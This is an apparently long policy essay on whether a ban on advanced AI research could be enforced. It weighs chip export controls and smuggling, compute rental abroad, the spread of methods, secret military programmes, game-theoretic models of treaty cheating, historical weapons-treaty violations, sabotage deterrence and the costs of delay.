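By early December, Congress was close to passing stricter rules. Its leaders had agreed to add three bills to the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The bills would limit sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and require a way to tell which country an exported chip is in. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), pressure for the bills grew after reports that American intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive was a Chinese intelligence asset.

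### Renting chips abroad

For years, Chinese companies could rent many of the chips they weren't allowed to buy. The export rules covered shipments of hardware, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that providing computing power was a service outside those rules. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand for chips then rose in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, where data centres served customers in China. In 2025, Malaysia's government looked into a report that Chinese engineers had flown there to train AI models on Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out rented chips, so it understates how much restricted computing power Chinese companies could use.

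The Commerce Department began to close these gaps in 2026. Daily Tribune's *Washington closes chip export loophole* (2026) reports that, under new guidance, the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences to obtain advanced chips. Since a rule on renting was issued in November, exporters have also needed a licence if they know that the chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 758 H100s provide. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates.

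The bureau now claims that renting had been illegal since 2023 if a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. That would surprise many of the companies involved, given the bureau's earlier advice. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the bureau has authority for everything in the new rule, because Congress never passed a bill that would have given it power over remote access. Most of the renting before November 2026 is therefore better described as using a gap in the law than as a crime.

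The new rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) summarises a CBS News investigation which found that American companies with Chinese owners had obtained advanced chips and that some had leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia.

The threshold is also high compared with what researchers need. At full speed, 758 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in a little over two weeks. A rule like this can hinder the training of frontier models, but it would hardly affect the small experiments that often lead to better algorithms.

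### How quickly methods spread

AI methods spread much more easily than chips. Arbel and Tokson call AI knowledge "leaky" and describe several ways it spreads. Some companies publish their methods or models. Others reverse-engineer a rival's product, as Meta reportedly did with DeepSeek's. Anthropic has also accused three Chinese developers of training their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models, collected in more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

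Secrecy did not keep OpenAI ahead for long with o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said little about how o1 worked when it released the model in September 2024, but DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson think o1's release mattered because it showed competitors that the approach worked, and so where to put their effort. An effective research ban would prevent that kind of signal, because nobody could release the first model openly.

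An Epoch AI comparison published in January 2026 found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, close to ChinaTalk's estimate. The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are mostly Chinese, so models not far behind the frontier are available almost everywhere. But the gap between finished models depends on chips, data and money as well as methods, so it doesn't show how long a particular method would stay secret.

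Some technical knowledge is much harder to copy. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the most advanced lithography machines, where the leaders have stayed ahead for decades. Those industries depend on expensive factories and on manufacturing skills that people can't learn from a paper, while a new algorithm often needs neither.

The United States wrote one general export control on the weights of advanced closed models, as part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. Nobody therefore knows how well the control would have worked.

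### Have researchers and companies moved?

Critics also expect strict rules to drive AI researchers and companies abroad. Nobody seems to have counted how many have left a country for this reason, and more of the public examples are threats to leave than actual moves. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. He took this back within days, and OpenAI later opened offices in Paris and Munich. In 2024 the company warned a proposed safety law could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. The governor vetoed that bill but signed a milder one the next year, and OpenAI is still based in San Francisco.

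Companies have been more willing to withhold products. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU months later than in the United States because of privacy questions. In 2024 Meta refused to give anyone based in the EU a license for new Llama models that could interpret images, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Privacy law seems to have mattered more than AI law in both cases, and neither company had to move any research.

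The clearest relocations of AI companies and staff have been out of China. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and laid off most of its Chinese staff. By then, American rules restricted investment in Chinese AI companies and chip sales to China. In 2024 Microsoft asked several hundred employees in China, many of whom worked on AI, to consider transferring to other countries. Neither case involved escaping a limit on research. If anything, they suggest that access to chips and investment influences where AI companies locate at least as much as avoiding rules does. That would make it hard to rebuild a frontier laboratory in a country with neither chips nor investment.

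A few researchers with new ideas could move more easily than a whole laboratory. Barnett warns that researchers who moved to countries that refused to cooperate with inspectors would be hard to track and interview about their work.

Ordinary users have evaded an AI restriction within days. In the spring of 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's privacy regulator. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time. But ChatGPT was still running in other countries, so Italians only had to reach an existing service.

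### Do developers follow the current rules?

Most leading developers have so far accepted the rules on AI models, at least on paper. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code that developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. About two dozen companies had signed it by the start of August, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign because it thought the code went further than the Act, and no major Chinese developer was among the first signatories. The Act applies to companies whether or not they sign, but the Commission couldn't fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

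California's law on frontier models took effect in January 2026. The leading developers have published the safety frameworks it requires, though most had already published something similar. In February a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without the safeguards OpenAI had promised in its framework. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected that developers might follow only the letter of a rule, and this dispute is a small example of that problem.

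None of this is much evidence of whether companies would comply with a research ban, because publishing a safety framework costs a large company very little, while giving up research on better models could cost it most of its future income.

### Do the leaks show that controls fail?

Critics say that export controls are evaded and that they encourage China to make its own chips. A former congressman makes the second argument in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). He voted in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions, and says foreign companies responded by building satellites without American parts. He sees the same happening with AI chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 of them in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

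Defenders reply that the controls have kept China short of compute. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Smuggled chips are also expensive, and Nvidia refuses to repair or support them. In one case that Epoch AI lists, chips worth about $50 million sold for $103 million. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

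Huawei's growth doesn't contradict these figures, because Nvidia makes many more chips and better ones. Companies also asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China in about six months, which suggests that smugglers had met only a small part of the demand, although companies may have asked for more than they needed. The defenders have the better case on hardware, but their case is weaker on models, since Chinese developers with far less compute have stayed within about seven months of the frontier. That gap is still a delay, but some of it would probably exist without the controls.

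The smuggling figures may be higher than they would be under a treaty. Reselling restricted American chips isn't a crime in China, so sellers there can advertise, and the American government has to enforce its rules with little help from China. If China had signed an agreement and meant to keep it, Chinese police could arrest the sellers. The figures are of very little use for predicting what would happen if China signed and then cheated.

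The record of chip controls probably overstates how well controls on ideas would work. Epoch AI could estimate chip smuggling from missing servers, customs records and online advertisements, but a researcher who explains a training method to a friend leaves no such evidence. Ideas are also easier to spread, because both the researcher and the friend can then teach the method to others, while a smuggler has to move every chip separately.

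Past smuggling could also make a future research ban harder to enforce. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may be missing from the sales and financial records a government would use to find them. He also warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips. If Epoch AI's central estimate is right, the chips already smuggled into China could fill more than 40,000 clusters, each of the largest size the draft agreement would leave unmonitored.

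## Would restrictions move research into military programmes?

A government that wanted to continue banned research could take chips from its own companies instead of smuggling them, hire researchers with secret funds and keep inspectors out of its military bases. If the ban exempted defence, it could do the research in a military programme without breaking the rules. McGinnis thought governments would carry on because AI gives them a military advantage, but they would have to consider what would happen if a rival found out, or if their own engineers lost control of what they had built.

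### When cheating pays

Suppose two states have agreed to stop research towards superintelligence, and each can either keep the agreement or race in secret. The table gives invented values for the four outcomes, with State A's value first.

| | State B restrains itself | State B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| State A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If neither state could find out what the other was doing, each would do better by racing. By racing, State A would get 4 instead of 3 if State B restrained itself, and 1 instead of 0 if State B also raced. The same is true for State B, so both would race and get 1, although both would have got 3 if they had restrained themselves. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

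Cheating is less attractive if the other state might discover it and start racing too. If the chance of discovery is p, cheating is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. That is less than 3 once p exceeds one third, so inspectors wouldn't have to catch every secret programme to make the agreement worth keeping. But the required chance of discovery rises steeply with the value of winning alone. If that were worth 10, as it might be to a leader who expected to dominate the world, the chance of discovery would have to exceed about 78 percent.

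Secret programmes also have to be discovered early. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, warn that a single violation might make the cheat too powerful for anyone to retaliate. Negotiators would therefore have to judge whether other states would have time to stop a secret programme between its discovery and its success. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a game to model this window for responding and what it would take to deter a cheat. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which is about security features built into chips, makes the fairly hopeful argument that a state that detects cheating can abandon the agreement at once, so the cheat has little time to build a large lead.

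Superintelligence also differs from most weapons because it might harm the state that builds it. If a lone racer has a probability q of causing a catastrophe worth −10, racing is worth 4(1 − q) − 10q, or 4 − 14q, even if nobody discovers the programme. That is less than 3 once q exceeds about 7 percent. The two deterrents also combine, so with a 3 percent risk of catastrophe, a 23 percent chance of discovery would be enough to make cheating worse than complying.

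A risk of catastrophe doesn't always remove the need for trust, though. Suppose the risk is 10 percent whether one state races or both do, and a catastrophe hits both. State A would rather hold back if State B does, but would still rather race if State B races. It would have to be at least 69 percent sure that State B would hold back before it did better by holding back too. If a second racer raised the risk to 20 percent, State A would do better to hold back whatever State B did.

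Leaders would act on their beliefs about these risks, which could easily be wrong. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to look into nuclear weapons, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. A leader who trusts the engineers may also think there is almost no risk of catastrophe, in which case only the fear of being caught would prevent cheating.

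### What the published models assume

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race between states as a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, a state's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a constant, so any state that pauses alone to improve safety becomes less secure. But the formula has no term for a catastrophe, so the conclusion that rivals will race follows almost directly from the assumptions.

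*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between two states. Its variables are the gap between them, the winner's advantage, uncertainty about the technology and the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence. In this model, pausing can be in a state's own interest if the expected cost of losing control is high enough.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is also its chance of avoiding disaster. If the winner avoids disaster, it gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity towards each other. If there is a disaster,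 every team gets 0.

If n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1. More teams and more enmity (e) therefore make the race more dangerous. The next table applies the model's formulas with μ set to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
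| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

If a ban replaced five moderately competitive companies with two hostile military programmes, and each team knew only its own capability, the risk would fall slightly, from 72 to 67 percent, because having fewer racers would more than offset the greater hostility. These percentages aren't forecasts, and a higher μ would lower them. But the comparison suggests that moving research into the military wouldn't necessarily make a race more dangerous, particularly if it left fewer competitors.

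The effect of secrecy is harder to assess. In this model, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, but a secret military programme would presumably know something about its own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, extend the model to two states and allow for luck, which matters less as what they call decisiveness rises. A lead of 0.2 gives a state a 55 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and 98 percent when it is 20. They find that states take more risks when each knows only its own capability than when both capabilities are public, unless decisiveness is high. When capabilities are public, states that are far apart compete less, though states that are close may abandon safety to get ahead. So driving research into secret programmes would probably add to the danger in a race where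 luck matters a lot.

Neither model lets a team drop out or an inspector catch it, so both describe a race that is already under way. Other models cover how rivals might avoid one. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind generally holds back from using a risky technology if the rivals are only moderately hostile or it is not very capable. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the weaker state gives up one technology in exchange for the leader's other discoveries. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that rivals can observe a developer's new capability only after a delay, which is realistic for AI and makes it harder to respond to cheating in time.

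### The same problem among companies

AI companies also have to decide whether to hold back when their competitors might not. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development if its safeguards fell too far behind the capabilities of its models. It weakened the promise in February 2026. The Edge Singapore reports that the company would no longer delay potentially dangerous development if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

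Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls this a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In a post about the new policy, Anthropic (2026) said it also made the change because tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and because one company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place by itself. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic employee who had pushed for the change, adds that the old policy always allowed the company to drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones.

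Some commitments in the new policy apply only when Anthropic is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. A state in the two-state game would want the same assurance about the other state. But a government can pass a law that binds all the companies in its country, and states have no equivalent authority above them. Anthropic's change is good evidence that voluntary promises are fragile under competition, and weaker evidence that states would break a treaty with inspections.

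### What states have hidden before

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed infected meat, an explanation that some Western scientists found plausible.

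The outside world learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes and defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British leaders pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about Pasechnik's account, and their inspectors visited several sites in January 1991. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories to foreign inspectors. Ken Alibek, formerly Biopreparat's deputy director, later said he had believed the United States was cheating too.

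Biopreparat employed more than 30,000 people at its peak, by Alibek's account. If it averaged 20,000 over 15 years and only Pasechnik exposed it, that is one exposure per 300,000 person-years. At that rate, a secret AI project with 287 staff, the number Baker and colleagues counted for GPT-4, would have only about a 0.1 percent chance of exposure each year. Many of Biopreparat's staff didn't know what their work was for, Soviet citizens could rarely travel abroad, and the convention had no inspectors for them to contact. The rate could be much higher in a more open country with good protection for whistleblowers, but Biopreparat is a strong reason not to rely on staff numbers alone to expose a secret project.

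Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme even though it belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and admitted inspectors. Inspectors regularly visited declared facilities at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraqi scientists did secret work elsewhere in the same complex. Iraq enriched uranium partly with huge electromagnets, which the United States had used in the 1940s and then abandoned. Western intelligence agencies weren't looking for this method, since they considered it obsolete.

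The programme stayed largely hidden for about a decade, until Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to accept much more intrusive inspections. Defectors helped inspectors find out where to look. In June 1991 a team photographed trucks carrying the equipment away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted more after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run its weapons programmes, defected in 1995.

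| Programme | Rules at the time | How long it stayed hidden | How it came to light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet biological weapons | Treaty without inspections | About 15 years, despite suspicions | Defector |
| Iraq, nuclear | NPT, with inspections of declared sites | About ten years | Defeat in war, defectors and searches |
| Libya, nuclear | NPT, with inspections of declared sites | Several years | Intelligence on its suppliers, then a seized shipment |
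| Taiwan, nuclear | NPT, with inspections of declared sites | Repeatedly suspected | An official working for the CIA |
| South Africa, nuclear | Outside the NPT until 1991 | Suspected from 1977 | Its own announcement in 1993 |

The last three gave up their programmes. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them as the Cold War and the fighting near its borders ended. Outsiders didn't know how many bombs it had, but Soviet and American satellites detected a test site in the Kalahari Desert in 1977, so Emery-Xu and colleagues go too far in citing it as a country that developed nuclear weapons entirely undetected. Taiwan stopped under American pressure in 1988, after a senior nuclear official who had been informing the CIA left for the United States. Libya gave up in 2003, soon after Western governments intercepted a ship carrying parts for its uranium centrifuges.

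These countries could give up nuclear weapons without losing a competition between great powers. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers accepting verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They argue that states could give up biological weapons because they had nuclear ones, which deter enemies better and don't risk infecting the user's own troops. The United States signed a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972, when the technology hardly worked, and withdrew once the technology looked more promising.

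This is strong evidence that a treaty on military AI would be unusual. But a major power that gives up one weapon nearly always has others, so almost any successful treaty can be seen as one that left states with a substitute. A ban on superintelligence might look similar in hindsight, since states could keep their drones, cyber tools and existing AI models.

The list is also incomplete, because nobody can count programmes that are still secret. Even so, inspectors and intelligence agencies have to detect secret AI projects sooner than they detected Soviet biological weapons or Iraq's uranium, because a delay of ten years would probably be far too long if a secret project could succeed in two.

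### Military exemptions and defence programmes

Research can move into military programmes most easily when the law exempts them. The EU's AI Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company does the work. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI does not cover national defence. If a research ban had a similar exemption, a company could continue a banned project as a defence contractor.

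The Biological Weapons Convention has a narrower exception, which lets states keep small quantities of dangerous agents for protective purposes, such as testing vaccines and detectors. An outsider may struggle to tell that work from early weapons research. An exemption for defensive AI would be at least as hard to police, because a model that finds flaws in a country's own software can usually find them in an enemy's. The draft agreement of 2025 avoids the problem by applying its research bans to states themselves, so a secret military project would be a violation.

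American defence programmes already depend heavily on commercial AI. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Its budget request for 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, mostly drones and other uncrewed vehicles. These programmes mainly buy and adapt AI. They don't give the military a laboratory that could develop frontier models by itself, though a classified one might exist.

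Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence.

China's armed forces want to use AI throughout warfare, an approach official documents call "intelligentised" war. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied public Chinese military contracts from 2020 and estimated that the armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related equipment. The estimate excludes secret contracts, and spending has probably grown since. Chinese military researchers have also used commercial models. In 2024 Reuters reported that a group including members of the Academy of Military Science had adapted Meta's Llama into a tool for military intelligence.

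Armed forces depend on companies for AI models, which weakens the claim that a civilian ban would simply move research into the military. If companies stopped making better models, armed forces would lose their main source, at least for a while. They would have to build their own training teams and data centres or take over the companies'.

The United States and China have begun some diplomacy on AI. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, after President Trump met Xi, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. Such talks could reduce each side's fear that the other is racing, but a channel for discussing incidents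 is much less than an agreement to limit military research.

### Could a secret programme find the people and chips?

A ban might make it easier for a secret programme to hire researchers. Thousands of them would have lost their usual work, and a government could offer a few hundred a salary, colleagues and large numbers of chips. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, attracted biologists with better pay and equipment than they could get elsewhere. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, Japan, Russia and the European Community agreed to set up a centre in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian work, to make them less likely to work for other governments. A treaty on AI could include a similar scheme, which would probably cost little compared with what companies now spend on AI.

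Many researchers would refuse to join a military programme. Thousands of Google employees protested in 2018 against a Pentagon project that could have improved drone strikes, and the company let its contract lapse. But Emery-Xu and colleagues expect national loyalty to overcome such objections when international tension rises, citing Viennese workers who marched for peace in May 1914 and for war three months later. A government could also appeal to fear by telling recruits that a rival had already started its own programme. Foreign intelligence agencies might notice, however, if well-known researchers disappeared.

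Getting chips would be easier for the United States or China than for almost anyone else. If China's government diverted 1 percent of the country's lawful supply at the end of 2025, it would have the equivalent of 12,000 H100s. Running at full speed, they could reach the draft agreement's limit for a training run, 10²⁴ operations, in about a day. They would draw a little over 8 megawatts before cooling, and a large military base might be able to hide that much power use. The government would have to take the chips before inspectors counted the country's supply, or explain why they were missing.

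Barnett warns that states might already have many chips in sensitive military data centres and refuse to let them be counted. If a state also kept inspectors out of its classified research programmes, its rivals couldn't be sure that it had stopped the restricted research, even if it had.

States have reasons besides cheating to refuse inspections. An inspector looking for banned AI research could learn about a country's intelligence methods, its weapons or the weaknesses of its networks. The problem is worse for cyber weapons than for missiles, because a cyber weapon is often useless once the target knows which flaw it exploits. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that great powers have never submitted to monitoring as invasive as the nuclear inspections that smaller states accept.

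A partial solution would be to keep large AI clusters out of the most secret sites, so that inspectors would only have to confirm that none were there. As a last resort, Barnett suggests, states could switch off or disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states check them. Armed forces might well refuse, because they would lose the use of those chips. Neither measure would reveal small experiments in a secure building.

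### Deterrence by sabotage

States could also threaten to destroy a rival's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that any state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project by spoiling a training run with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, bombing the data centre.

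Rivals have reason to act because the project's owner could threaten their survival if the project succeeded, or endanger everyone by losing control of the AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that states are already close to this situation. To keep it stable, they recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let others see what happens inside them. They don't expect voluntary pauses by companies to stop the race. The threat of sabotage could also support a treaty, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites a 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project, a research group, for using that threat to sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

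In the two-state game, suppose sabotage leaves a discovered cheat with 0 instead of 1. Cheating is then the worse choice once the chance of discovery exceeds 25 percent, compared with 33 percent before. But the other state must be willing to carry out the sabotage. Suppose success restores its value of 3, while a war would be worth −10. If the chance of war is w, sabotage is worth 3 − 13w. Racing in response is worth 1, so sabotage is the better choice only if the chance of war is below about 15 percent. A state that expected its rival to put the chance of war higher than that might ignore the threat of sabotage and cheat.

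Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in 2025 that the strategy depends on states observing each other's progress, which is harder than its proponents acknowledge. A state might see a large data centre but miss the better algorithm that makes it dangerous. It might also mistake an ordinary commercial project for a bid for dominance and attack it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) similarly argues that AI work on commercial clouds is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, and that someone could copy a model before an attack destroyed the original.

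Nuclear deterrence has a clearer trigger than sabotage, because each side threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which would be hard to miss. Saboteurs would have to act before the dangerous system existed, on evidence that might be secret or wrong. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a sudden shift in power could make states quick to strike in a crisis.

Sabotage can also drive a programme underground. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq had bought from France. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the attack led Saddam Hussein to commit to a secret weapons programme, which relied on enriching uranium and grew much larger over the next decade. Historians disagree about how close Iraq was to a weapons programme before the attack. Repeated strikes on large data centres would still give a government a similar reason to scatter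 its chips and hide its researchers. The threat of sabotage is therefore more useful against large training runs that are hard to move than against the small experiments that a research ban would have most trouble detecting.

### Would armies do this research anyway?

Military AI has grown quickly without any ban on research, so today's defence budgets don't prove that a restriction would move research into military programmes.

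A ban could still move research into the military, since armed forces that could no longer buy better models from companies would have a reason to develop their own. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that companies currently lead AI research and are easier to regulate than states, but that building an international regime might prompt states to catch up. Every defence ministry would learn from the negotiations that its government considered superintelligence powerful enough to ban.

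How much research moved would also depend on how governments introduced the ban. If they restricted companies first and defence later, military laboratories would have time to hire the companies' researchers and buy their chips. A ban that covered both from the start would be harder to negotiate, but a government that wanted to continue would have to break it. It would have to hide the work from its rivals and most of its own officials, and do without the open research and commercial products that its armed forces now use.

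## Is a restriction that is partly evaded still worth having?

A ban on AI research could delay dangerous systems by years even if many people evaded it. The length of the delay would depend mostly on how much research continued. Scher's speculative guess is that 1 to 10 percent of the present effort would continue.

Suppose that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year when research is free, and that a share f of the effort continues under the ban. G is the gap, meaning how many times more compute a dangerous system needs than a hidden group can supply. If the logarithm of efficiency grows in proportion to effort, better methods will close the gap in T years:

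T = ln G / (f × ln r)

If progress followed the square root of effort instead, √f would replace f. The table shows how many years closing a hundredfold gap would take at the lowest and highest published rates of algorithmic progress.

| Effort that continues | 3-fold a year, proportional | 3-fold a year, square root | 60-fold a year, proportional | 60-fold a year, square root |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
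| 100% | 4.2 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 42 | 13 | 11 | 3.6 |
| 1% | 419 | 42 | 112 | 11 |

The 419-year figure is too long to take literally, since no trend in computing has lasted that long. But even in the worst case shown, the gap would take at least three times as long to close if only a tenth of the effort continued.

If a government limited only chips and training runs, researchers could still look for better methods, so the times for 100 percent of research effort would apply. If it also banned that research and a tenth of the effort continued anyway, it would gain another 2.4 to 38 years. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the limit on compute would already slow the search for better methods.

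Evaders could also narrow the gap by getting more chips. If they linked ten hidden clusters, the gap would shrink from a hundredfold to tenfold and all the times in the table would halve. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the data transfers that training across linked clusters would need, though a competent group might disguise the transfers.

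### Who would still be doing the research?

The formula assumes that the people who keep working are about as good as the people who stop. If the remaining tenth had produced 40 percent of earlier progress, the 42 years would fall to about ten. But the people who keep working could also be worse than those who stop, because the best-known researchers are the easiest to watch and could easily find well-paid legal work.

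Automated research could matter more than who the evaders are. The threat of prison may deter most people, but one willing person can run many copies of an AI system. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. The amount of research that continued would then depend mainly on how many chips the evaders had. By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought about 3 percent of the world's AI compute into China. A state that controlled that many chips could use them for research with a fairly small staff, so Scher's range might be too low. However, he notes that researchers still disagree about how much a shortage of compute holds back AI research.

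An average also doesn't show how much more dangerous a state project can be than a hobbyist's. If 99 small projects each had a 0.1 percent chance per year of building a dangerous system, and one state project had a 5 percent chance, the combined chance would be about 14 percent per year. A ban that stopped all the small projects but missed the state's would remove 99 percent of the projects and only about two thirds of the risk. The remaining 5 percent chance per year would give a 64 percent chance over twenty years.

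A single successful evasion would be hard to undo. Developers spread copies of a model across many chips during training and save many intermediate versions, so a state that deleted a dangerous model couldn't prove to its rivals that no copies were left. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem. Governments would then have to monitor the chips that run AI, perhaps down to very small clusters if the model had leaked.

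In the example, the yearly risk still falls from 14 percent to 5 percent, even though the ban misses the most dangerous project. A partly evaded ban would be worse than no ban only if it made the remaining research so much more dangerous that this outweighed the benefit of the delay. That could happen, because people willing to break the law are less likely to believe in the danger and can't ask outside experts to check their work. Suppose a ban cut the chance that anyone builds superintelligence in the next twenty years from 60 to 20 percent, but raised the chance of catastrophe if someone does build it from 20 to 50 percent. The overall risk would fall only from 12 to 10 percent. If the chance of catastrophe rose to 70 percent, the overall risk would be 14 percent and the ban would have done harm.

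### What slower research would cost

A ban would also delay the benefits of better AI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. McGinnis expected AI to help governments predict the effects of other new technologies, and so prevent disasters and avoid banning useful inventions out of needless fear.

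Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, add that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so slowing it down could make a catastrophe more likely. They cite nuclear power as a warning. Regulation made it too expensive to compete, and they think hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that nuclear plants could have prevented.

A rough calculation shows how much a delay would have to reduce risk to be justified. About 60 million people die each year. If unrestricted AI would soon prevent one death in twenty, a ten-year delay would lead to 30 million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would have to lower the chance of human extinction by 0.4 percentage points to make up for those deaths. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, which is closer to what Amodei hopes for, the figure would be 3.7 points.

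Someone who thinks a partly evaded ban would reduce the risk of extinction by ten percentage points should therefore support it even on optimistic assumptions about medicine, while someone who expects a reduction of a tenth of a point should oppose it. The calculation can't settle the question, because it leaves out economic growth, future generations and any other catastrophes that AI might prevent, but it shows that the size of the risk matters more than the exact amount of evasion.

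The benefits lost to a restriction also depend on what stays legal. The draft agreement's exceptions for existing models and medical technology would preserve some benefits, but not those that only more capable general models could provide.

### How the alternatives compare

| Policy | What an evader must do | Cost to lawful research | Loss if a rival cheats | Can governments reverse it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
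| Research ban with limits on chips and training | Hide experiments, then find enough chips | High | High, since researchers have lost practice | Yes, but teams take time to rebuild |
| Limits on chips and training only | Hide chips or find better methods | Low for small experiments | Fairly high, but researchers can restart sooner | Yes |
| Licensing and audit of large developers | Stay small, mislead auditors or move abroad | Low to moderate | None, since rivals have promised nothing | Yes, though rules tend to persist |
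| Public funding of safe AI | Nothing | None | None | Funding yes, discoveries no |
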